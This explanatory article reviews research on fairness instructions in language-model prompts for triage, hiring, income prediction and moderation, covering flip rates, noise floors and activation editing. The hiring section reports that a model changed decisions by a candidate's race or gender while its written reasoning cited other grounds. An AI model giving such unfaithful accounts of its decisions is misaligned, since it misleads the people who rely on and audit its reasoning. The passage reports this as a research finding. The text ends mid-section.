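# Fairness instructions in prompts: when telling a language model not to discriminate makes its decisions less stable

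## What a fairness instruction is and how its effect is measured

A fairness instruction is a sentence in a language model's prompt that tells the model to be fair, or to ignore certain personal characteristics, when it makes a decision about someone. Some studies call it a debiasing prompt or an anti-bias prompt. Hospitals are piloting language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, and businesses use such models to screen job applicants, assess loans and grade the work of call-centre staff. The models learned from human writing that contains prejudices, so an organisation that deploys one has reason to worry that gender, race or age will affect the model's decisions. These characteristics are called protected attributes because law or policy restricts their use in decisions.

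Asking the model not to discriminate is the obvious first thing to try, and researchers have tested it in several of these settings. The instruction reduced bias in some experiments and did nothing in others. In still others, the researchers' chosen measure of bias got worse. For example, the model might change its decision more often than it did without the instruction when only the person's gender or neighbourhood changed. The results differ partly because researchers tested different models and partly because they measured bias in different ways.

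### Where the instruction goes

The organisation writes one system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the description of every case. The model receives both and writes an answer. Ordinary software then extracts the decision from that answer.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used standing instructions that cast the model as an experienced triage nurse and asked for a brief justification and a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). Each case listed the patient's name, age and gender, then the main complaint, vital signs, history and medications, all in a few lines. To test a fairness instruction, they added wording that included "Base your decision ONLY on clinical severity indicators" and "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment."

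*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, explains how a model processes a prompt. The model takes in the system prompt and the case as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The process then repeats with that token added to the sequence. A fairness instruction is more text in this sequence. Unlike deleting the gender column from a spreadsheet formula, adding the instruction does not guarantee that gender is excluded, because the word "female" is still in the prompt and still feeds into the scores. The instruction may shift those scores in the intended direction or in some other direction, and only a test will show which.

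Fairness instructions appeal to deployers because they are easy to use. A deployer adds one sentence to the prompt and needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). The main alternatives take more effort. One is blinding, which removes the protected attributes from the input. The other is changing the weights, by further training or direct editing, which customers of a commercial model usually can't do.

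### Matched pairs

Nearly all research on fairness instructions uses matched pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ only in a protected attribute or in a signal of it, such as a name. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) opens with two résumés that are identical except that one belongs to James Smith and the other to Jamal Washington. If the model recommends an interview for James and not for Jamal, the difference can't be due to their qualifications. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs from real hospital records by changing the patient's gender and inventing a first name to match, while keeping the complaint, vital signs and medications the same. They left another 22 cases unpaired, including pregnancies, because changing the gender would have made no medical sense.

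The idea behind the matched pair comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to an individual, on their account, if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other recorded facts about the person and Ŷ for the system's prediction. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

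P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

where Ŷ(a′) stands for the prediction the system would have made had this person's attribute been a′. Both sides of the equation concern the same actual person, with record x and attribute a. The comparison is with that person's own hypothetical double, and not with some other applicant who happens to look similar on paper.

This is more demanding than a matched-pair test. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge that group, even if race appears nowhere in its data. Car colour is a proxy here, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. A matched-pair test that changes the driver's race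 but keeps the car red would miss the problem, because both prices would be the same. The pricing is still unfair in Kusner and colleagues' sense, since the same driver, born into another group, might well have bought a blue car. The example also counts against blinding, which the paper calls "fairness through unawareness".

So a clean result on matched pairs rules out less than it might seem to. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose which counterfactual worlds to compare. For a 60-year-old man with chest pain, that includes deciding whether his female counterpart would have the same list of medications. Young and Matthews keep the list fixed, which is the right choice for testing whether the word "female" and a woman's name change the answer. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality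 Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a test that changes the names and pronouns of call-centre agents in transcripts. The paper acknowledges the test's limits, treating fairness as consistency under controlled changes "rather than as a formal causal property".

### Flip rate, direction ratio and group gap

Take N matched pairs, each with a male and a female version, and a yes-or-no decision such as whether to offer an interview. Let W be the number of pairs in which only the woman's version gets a no, and M the number in which only the man's version does. Three measures then do most of the work in this literature:

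flip rate = (W + M) / N

direction ratio = W / M

group gap = | share of women's versions that get a yes − share of men's versions that get a yes |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model decides the two versions differently. It resembles older measures such as the "Unfairness Score", which the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes as the fraction of people whose predicted outcome would change if their demographic information did. The direction ratio compares the number of flips that disadvantage one group with the number that disadvantage the other, so a ratio of 1 means the flips disadvantage both groups equally often. The group gap compares the groups' overall rates without using the pairing. Young and Matthews measure it as the difference between women's and men's chances of being placed in one of the two most urgent levels.

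For yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs, a pair that doesn't flip adds equally to both groups' totals. Only flips can create a group gap, so its formula reduces to |W − M| / N. The group gap therefore depends on the difference between the counts of the two kinds of flip, while the flip rate depends on their sum.

That difference can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 pairs, and each answers yes to both versions in 500 of them. Model A flips 60 pairs against women and 60 against men, so 560 women and 560 men get a yes. Model B flips 40 pairs against women and none against men, so 500 women and 540 men get a yes.

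| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips against women | 60 | 40 |
| Flips against men | 60 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 4% |
| Direction ratio | 1 | no finite value (40 to 0) |
| Group gap | 0 | 4 percentage points |

Model B is three times better by flip rate, but by the other two measures Model A shows no bias and Model B discriminates against women. Chance does not explain Model B's result, because if each flip were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all 40 going against women would be about one in a trillion. Most people would probably call Model B the biased one. Model A still has a serious fault, because 120 of the 1,000 applicants get an answer that depends on a detail that should not matter. A woman who lost an interview that way is no better off because a man lost one too.

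Now suppose that Model B is a model without a fairness instruction, and Model A is the same model with one. Adding the instruction has tripled the flip rate and eliminated the group gap. From the same data, one research team could report that the instruction backfired and another that it succeeded, and neither would have made an error. A claim that the instruction reduced bias is therefore unclear unless it names the measure. Young and Matthews found that the measures diverged in real models.

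Each measure also has limits. The direction ratio is unreliable when there are few flips, because 2 flips against 1 give the same ratio as 200 against 100. The flip rate does not reflect the size of a change, so a patient who moves from level 2 to level 3 counts the same as one who moves from level 2 to level 5. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues therefore also report the average difference in score between the two versions. The shortcut for the group gap also fails on a scale with several levels, because a flip between levels 3 and 4 raises the flip rate but does not change a gap that compares only levels 1 and 2 with the rest. None of the three measures shows whether the decisions are good, so a model that put every patient at level 1 would have no flips and no gap despite being useless for triage.

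### Temperature 0, repeat tests and the noise floor

A flip has a duller possible explanation than bias, which is that the model would have changed its answer anyway. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If the candidates have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then the probability of candidate i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

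Suppose a model is choosing between only "2" and "3" as a patient's urgency level, and "2" scores one point higher. At temperature 1, the model picks "2" about 73% of the time, and two runs on the identical case disagree about 39% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it picks "2" about 88% of the time. At temperature 0, the limiting case, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Researchers who run matched pairs therefore prefer to keep the temperature at or near 0, as Young and Matthews did and as Basu and Chakraborty did.

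A model can still give different answers to the same request at temperature 0, although in principle this setting should make it perfectly repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

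The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer to one request can therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. When He replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

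Rounding errors this small change a model's choice only when the top two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and when it processed the same text in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. Running the text alone a second time produced no changes. A long answer has many steps, though, and one early change can alter everything after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, without the remedy that the paper proposes, 53.8% of full answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Most of these differences are presumably harmless changes of wording, but when a patient is on the border between two urgency levels, the token that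 changes may be the one that states the decision.

Many of the newest models don't accept a temperature of 0. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, and that a setting of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out. OpenAI also rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models. Anyone who audits these models has to accept the randomness of the default setting, which is more reason to measure it.

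The noise floor is the rate at which a model's decisions change when nothing relevant in the input has changed. A repeat test measures it by sending the model the identical input twice and counting how often the decision changes. Young and Matthews did this with 500 cases on one of their five models, Gemini 3 Flash, and 2 of the 499 usable pairs changed, or 0.4%. Harmless rewording gives another kind of noise floor, which is often higher. Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 cases and put their floor at about 5%. A flip rate means little unless it is compared with a noise floor for the same model, task and prompt, including any fairness instruction.

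A minimum threshold for the flip rate can also mislead. Both of these studies treat a flip rate of up to 5% as compatible with noise, so Model B, at 4%, would pass on that rule alone. But random noise should produce flips against men about as often as against women, and all 40 of Model B's flips went against women. The direction ratio can also mislead when used alone. Suppose a fairness instruction left Model B's 40 flips in place and added 60 random flips in each direction, for a total of 100 against women and 60 against men. The flip rate would rise from 4% to 16%, and the group gap would stay at 4 percentage points. But the direction ratio would fall to about 1.7, and someone who looked only at that ratio would conclude that the instruction had made the model fairer.

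## The 2023 and 2024 studies in which instructions seemed to work

The belief that one well-worded sentence can remove most of a model's discrimination comes largely from two papers that Anthropic researchers published in 2023. In earlier work, researchers had given ethical advice in plain English to RoBERTa-large, a model with 345 million parameters, and its answers were no less biased afterwards. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on models with up to 175 billion parameters, and the answers became less biased.

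### Moral self-correction

Their models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The team asked each test question in three forms. The first was the question alone, the second added a fairness instruction, and the third also had the model reason aloud about how to avoid bias before it answered. In one test, the instruction asked for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes.

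One test used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is that it can't be determined. The bias score rises when a model picks the stereotyped person instead. In the largest model, the instruction cut this score by about 43%, and the instruction combined with reasoning aloud cut it by about 84%. The instruction helped larger models more, and Ganguli and colleagues put the threshold for responding to it at about 22 billion parameters.

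Another test used matched pairs of prompts that differed only in a student's race. In each prompt, a law professor asks whether to admit the student to an oversubscribed class and gives the student's race, sex, entrance-exam score and grades. The team measured the group gap as the average difference in the model's probability of recommending admission, instead of comparing its decisions. When given only the question, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. When also given the instruction and asked to reason aloud, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. The gap reversed direction and more than doubled in size, which is a backfire if the goal is equal treatment. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on the goal, and noted that some institutions may want to correct for past injustice where the law allows it.

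The effect also depended on how much RLHF the model had received. Given the same instruction each time, without the reasoning step, the largest model was 15 points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of RLHF. It treated the two groups equally at about 600 steps, and after 1,000 it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students.

Little of this reached a wider audience. MIT Technology Review's *Language models might be able to self-correct biases—if you ask them* (2023) summed up the finding as "all we have to do is ask". In April 2023 Anthropic sent policymakers a memo with the same title as the paper, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). The memo said that people can get models to avoid discriminatory outputs "simply by asking for an impartial or non-discriminatory response". It mentions that models can reach parity in the admissions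 test but leaves out the over-correction.

Other researchers disagreed about what the models were doing. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, accepted that such instructions help but wrote that no one yet knew how or why.

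### Seventy hypothetical decisions

The admissions test covered one decision and two races. In December 2023 a second Anthropic team published a much broader test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The team had a language model propose situations in which someone must accept or reject a person, then write a paragraph-long case for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. They read all 96 cases and kept 70, including serious decisions such as approving a mortgage, granting parole or approving an organ transplant, and lighter ones such as accepting a returned purchase or going on a date. In every case "yes" favours the person. The team had asked for cases that lean towards yes but contain some considerations against, such as a job applicant with excellent references who would need a lot of training.

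They filled the blanks in two ways. The explicit version states the person's age, race and gender. Nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups make 135 combinations, so the 70 cases produce 9,450 prompts. The implicit version states the age but conveys race and gender only through pronouns and a name, such as Jalen Washington.

The model under test was Claude 2.0. Instead of collecting a single answer per prompt, the team read off the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They converted this probability p into log-odds:

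logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a group can still show an advantage in cases where almost everyone gets a yes. The team then fitted a mixed-effects regression, a statistical model that separates the average effect of each characteristic from its variation between decisions:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y holds the log-odds for all the prompts and X records each person's age, race and gender. The coefficients β give the average effect of each characteristic across the 70 decisions. Z and u let the starting level and the effects differ between decisions, so that race can matter more for visas than for loans, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The comparison person is a white man aged 60. A group's discrimination score is its coefficient, which is positive if the model favours the group over the comparison person, negative if it disfavours the group, and 0 if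 it treats them alike. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

Without any fairness instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women over men, non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. The preferences by race and for non-binary people were smaller when the model had to infer these characteristics from names, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The names may explain part of that drop, because human raters matched only 58% of the Black names and 39% of the non-binary ones to the intended group. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that one possible cause of the favouritism was that training meant to counteract racism and sexism had generalised too far.

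### Which sentences worked best

The team then tested several additions to the prompt. The simplest was a statement that it was "really important" that demographic characteristics not influence the decision, and variants repeated "really" two or four times. Another addition ruled out affirmative action.

A longer addition began with the same plea, then prohibited discrimination either against or in favour of historically disadvantaged groups and warned of "negative legal ramifications for us". Another told the model that the full profile was included only because of "a technical quirk in our system", that using protected characteristics was not legal, and that it should imagine the profile without them. In effect, this asks the model to do its own blinding. One prompt combined the legal warning with the imagined redaction.

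The remaining additions resembled those of Ganguli and colleagues. One asked for an unbiased answer, and another asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias. A third also told the model that its biases tended to favour groups that had historically suffered discrimination.

The legal warning, the imagined redaction and the combination of the two worked best. The first two brought the discrimination score, averaged over seven characteristics, down to about 0.15. For someone with a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 0.15 corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points in that chance. Some of the other additions reduced the score less.

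Tamkin and colleagues saw that a model could reach a score of 0 by giving everyone the same answer, so they also checked how much each addition changed the decisions. With either the legal warning or the imagined redaction, the new decisions correlated with the originals at about 0.92. This shows that the model still distinguished between cases. It is weaker evidence that individual decisions stayed the same, because a correlation ignores any shift that affects everyone equally. If an instruction lowered every person's chance of a yes by 10 percentage points, the correlation would be 1, even though some people would have gone from a yes to a no. The original decisions are also an odd standard, since they contain the discrimination that the instruction should remove. Decisions on profiles that actually lacked the protected characteristics would be a better standard.

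These are still good results, and the paper deserves its influence. But for race and gender, most of the bias the instructions removed was favouritism towards women and minorities, whereas most deployers worry about bias against these groups. The team also rewrote the cases in other styles, such as a formal list of bullet points or the voice of an anxious decision-maker. The direction of the bias was consistent, but its size varied about as much between styles as between fairness instructions. An organisation that copied the most effective instruction into a differently written prompt could not count on a score of 0.15.

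### Predicting incomes and moderating comments

Two studies from 2024 tested fairness instructions on real data. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara and colleagues (2024) gave models census records from 1994 and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their 1,000 test cases contained equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group were high earners, so a perfectly accurate model would predict a high income equally often for both. The women's rate divided by the men's would then be 1. The team tried eight fairness instructions, seven based on formal definitions of fairness and one general. The table gives results for four of them, using prompts without worked examples.

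| Instruction | GPT-4: women's rate ÷ men's | GPT-4: accuracy | Gemini: women's rate ÷ men's | Gemini: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 76% | 0.71 | 75% |
| Do not consider gender | 0.70 | 79% | 0.60 | 72% |
| Ensure fair results | 0.66 | 78% | 0.50 | 70% |
| Same features, same result | 0.75 | 80% | 0.57 | 72% |
| Equal probability for men and women | 0.67 | 78% | 0.80 | 61% |

All eight instructions moved GPT-4's ratio towards 1, most of them only slightly, and its accuracy rose. Seven of the eight moved Gemini's ratio further from 1. The exception was the instruction that asked directly for equal rates, but it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 14 points. A general request for fairness clearly backfired, lowering Gemini's ratio from 0.71 to 0.50. People could easily remember the paper as good news because its abstract highlights GPT-4. Llama 2 mostly declined to guess anyone's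 income until the prompt included 20 worked examples. The instructions then lowered its average accuracy from 74% to 67%.

The trade-off now associated with this paper, fairer but somewhat less accurate results, comes from a later version. In 2026 Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues rewrote it around newer models and a new method, which shows the model 12 people at once so that it can compare the groups. They tested four definitions of group fairness on three datasets. Their fairness score is the share of batches in which the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by no more than 20 percentage points. Stating a definition raised this score and lowered accuracy in all 72 comparisons. Without worked examples, average accuracy fell from about 68% to about 58%. Half the people in each batch belong in each category, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the instructions removed more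 than half of the models' advantage over guessing. Some of the extra fairness probably came from models making fewer distinctions of any kind.

The rewritten paper also includes a matched-pair test, in which one prompt describes both a person and their counterpart from the other group. On the income data, an instruction to treat the two alike raised the share of pairs with matching answers from 62% to 99%. In deployment, the prompt never includes an applicant's hypothetical counterpart, so the model can't compare the two.

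Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, studied a different task, deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They used Google's PaLM 2 and measured false positives, harmless comments that the model flags as toxic. Compared with comments about Christians, the false-positive rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims and 48% higher for comments about Jews. The team then added instructions at three levels of specificity. The first was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision". The second asked for fairness towards comments about religion, and the third named the group, for example "comments that mention Judaism or Jewish people".

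None of the three prompts solved the problem. Depending on the wording, the model either became slightly more accurate but kept its high false-positive ratio, or lowered the ratio but became less accurate. The false-positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews were still about 40% higher than for comments about Christians. For Muslims that would be a real improvement on 89%, but Atwood and colleagues concluded that the prompts had "little to no impact" on fairness overall. Two mathematical methods did better. One adds a penalty for unequal false-positive rates during training, and the other uses a similar penalty to train a small second model that adjusts the first model's outputs.

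Atwood and colleagues were not surprised, because equal false-positive rates are a property of thousands of decisions taken together, and the model processes one comment at a time. It can't take into account whether it has already flagged too many harmless comments about Muslims. Tamkin and colleagues set an easier task, because a model can in principle disregard an applicant's race within a single case. A toxicity filter can't simply disregard religion, because it has to catch attacks on religious groups.

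### Few models, short cases and average gaps

The most encouraging results came from very few models. Tamkin and colleagues tested only Claude 2.0, and Ganguli and colleagues tested a single family of Anthropic research models. In the original *Few-Shot Fairness*, which compared models from different companies, the same sentences helped one model and harmed another.

The cases were also short and artificial. In the Anthropic studies, the model read a paragraph or less that stated the person's characteristics outright, and the fairness instruction made up a good part of the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer material, such as résumés and medical records, could change their conclusions. Similarly worded instructions later failed in more realistic hiring tests.

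Both Anthropic studies reported average differences between groups, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Neither reported a flip rate, and a discrimination score is not a substitute for one. If changing a person's gender lowers the probability of a yes from 90% to 80%, the log-odds fall by 0.81, which is a large effect, but the answer is yes both times if the model always gives its more likely answer. If the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the log-odds fall by only 0.08, but the decision flips. An instruction could therefore lower the average score but cause more flips if it moved many cases close to 50%. Researchers who later re-examined audits of this kind had to count the flips and work out how many were just noise.

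## Hiring: instructions that stop working when the case becomes realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the good results Tamkin and colleagues got on short cases carry over to hiring with real résumés. They added fairness instructions to prompts that were closer to what an employer would write. With these prompts, models that had looked fair on short prompts recommended Black candidates and women for interview more often than white candidates and men with the same résumé.

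### The same résumés with and without company details

The test used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers. The model received each résumé several times, with the name and pronouns changed to signal a Black or white man or woman. The prompt described the model as a candidate screening agent and required a "Yes" or "No" answer on whether to offer an interview.

Every prompt also contained one of four fairness instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Another was the legal warning that had worked well for Tamkin and colleagues. A third was to double-check for hidden assumptions, such as job requirements that screen out protected groups for no good reason. The longest was three paragraphs and included a warning that hiring systems can favour one group "even with good intentions".

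The simple version of the test gave no details about the employer. The realistic version added that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in three locations and included a long passage about the company's culture from its careers website. The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates or women.

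| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta details | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

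The race gap grew in all seven models. In most models the gender gap grew less than the race gap, and in Gemma 2 it hardly changed. GPT-4o already favoured women by nearly 4 points in the simple test, so that test was not entirely free of bias.

No wording worked well with every model. With Mistral, the legal warning held the race gap to 4 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15. With Gemini, the legal warning left a gap of 11 points, and the instruction about hidden assumptions left a gap of 5. The short legal reminder nearly closed GPT-4o's race gap but left women 8 points ahead of men. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because there were so few résumés.

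Part of the change may come from how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, the Gemma and Mistral models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so a preference could change few outcomes. With the Meta details, Mistral accepted only 40% and Gemma 3 12B 54%, and these two had the largest race gaps. The other two Gemma models still accepted about 80% and had the smallest gaps. The company details may therefore have exposed a preference that was already there. But selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no preference would flip about equally in both directions however selective it became.

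Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer helped, but not reliably. Karvonen and Marks tried this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with the Meta details the race gaps averaged between 0 and 4 points. When they added that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interview places, and that the model should accept only roughly the top 10% of IT professionals, the race gaps rose to about 8 points for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o. Some of the gender gaps were larger. With the short legal reminder, for example, GPT-4o recommended 35% of the women and 22% of the men.

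To test whether Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted those statements and reran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini. The gaps stayed about the same size. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black candidates and women.

However, they reported no results without a fairness instruction. Their data show that large gaps can persist despite an instruction, but not whether the instructions narrowed the gaps somewhat, widened them or had no effect.

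### College names and written reasons

To test whether blinding résumés would be enough, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta details and a fairness instruction in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B favoured the historically Black colleges by about 8 points, and the other two Gemma models by 2 to 3. A college's name can also suggest prestige or region, so race may not explain all of this. But an employer can't easily delete every such proxy, since education is a legitimate part of a résumé.

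The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in conditions where outcomes differed by a statistically significant amount, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can produce a longer chain of reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but it never acknowledged either in its reasoning. For example, it accepted a military IT specialist named Tamika Williams because the skills were "transferable", but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for a lack of experience at modern tech companies.

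Later work found bias in the same direction, but the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the attribute involved. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search in which one language model proposes attributes that might matter, rewrites each case with and without them, and checks whether the tested model's decisions change. They ran it on seven models, using résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Every race or gender effect that the search reported for hiring favoured women or candidates with Black-associated names, by about 3 to 5 points. The search reports an effect only if the reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, and this rule excluded many combinations of model and attribute. Reasoning that mentions gender only to dismiss it as irrelevant still counts as citing it.

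### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's activations instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes each token. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so moving the activations along that direction changes how strongly they represent the concept.

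The method starts by finding the direction for race. Karvonen and Marks ran the model on the short artificial cases from Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations at each layer, separately for the white and the Black versions. Call these averages r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation σ so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1:

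u = d / ‖d‖, where d = (r₊ − r₋) / σ

(They added a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Next they computed the point halfway between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model reads an actual résumé, the method moves every activation v to that halfway point:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the white candidates average 3 along the race direction and the Black candidates average 1. The edit sets every candidate to the halfway point, 2, whatever race the name suggests, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It applies at every layer and every token, and the same procedure handles gender. A simpler edit, setting the value to 0, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

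Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. The college result is also the best evidence that the colleges had worked as a signal of race, because the direction came from different cases. Gaps for individual instructions varied more, and with one of them Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5 points.

Karvonen and Marks measured the loss of ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. They also checked each model's overall acceptance rate, which changed by less than 2 points in the simple test. With the Meta details, the edit raised Gemma 3 12B's rate from 54% to 67%. They attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but before the edit even Black candidates were accepted only 59% of the time,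 so the edit must have changed something else too.

The larger obstacle is that the method requires access to the model's internals, so customers who reach GPT-4o or Claude through the company's servers can't use it.

### A lean that comes from training

If a model already leans towards women and minorities, a fairness instruction that pushes it to protect those groups could make the gap larger.

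Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the source of this preference. Across 177 occupations, they gave 29 models job requirements and two résumés at a time and asked which candidate to hire. The résumés explicitly stated gender, race and disability. The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of each characteristic from the effects of education, skills and experience.

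Twenty of the models had gone through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On average, these models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, about the same effect as an extra year of education. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and candidates who reported a disability 6% less often than those who reported none.

Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models with their pre-trained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, making each about five times as large. It increased the disability penalty by 152%. But the pre-trained models barely responded to demographics or qualifications, and post-training also raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10% to 50%.

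Models differ in which candidates they favour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 matched pairs with Black and white names, without a fairness instruction. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant lean by race or gender. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap. Its decision changed with the name in 15% of the pairs. About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

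A model can also favor one gender in hiring and the other in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries in two recruiter roles. The male version of the résumé got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The versions differed in wording as well as names, describing men with terms such as "decisive" and women with terms such as "empathetic", and the wording accounted for a good part of the gap.

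### Does the instruction add to the lean?

The overcorrection hypothesis is that post-training teaches a model to favour groups that have faced discrimination, and that a fairness instruction strengthens this tendency by mentioning discrimination. The admissions test by Ganguli and colleagues fits this well, since the model, given the same instruction, came to favour Black students as it received more RLHF.

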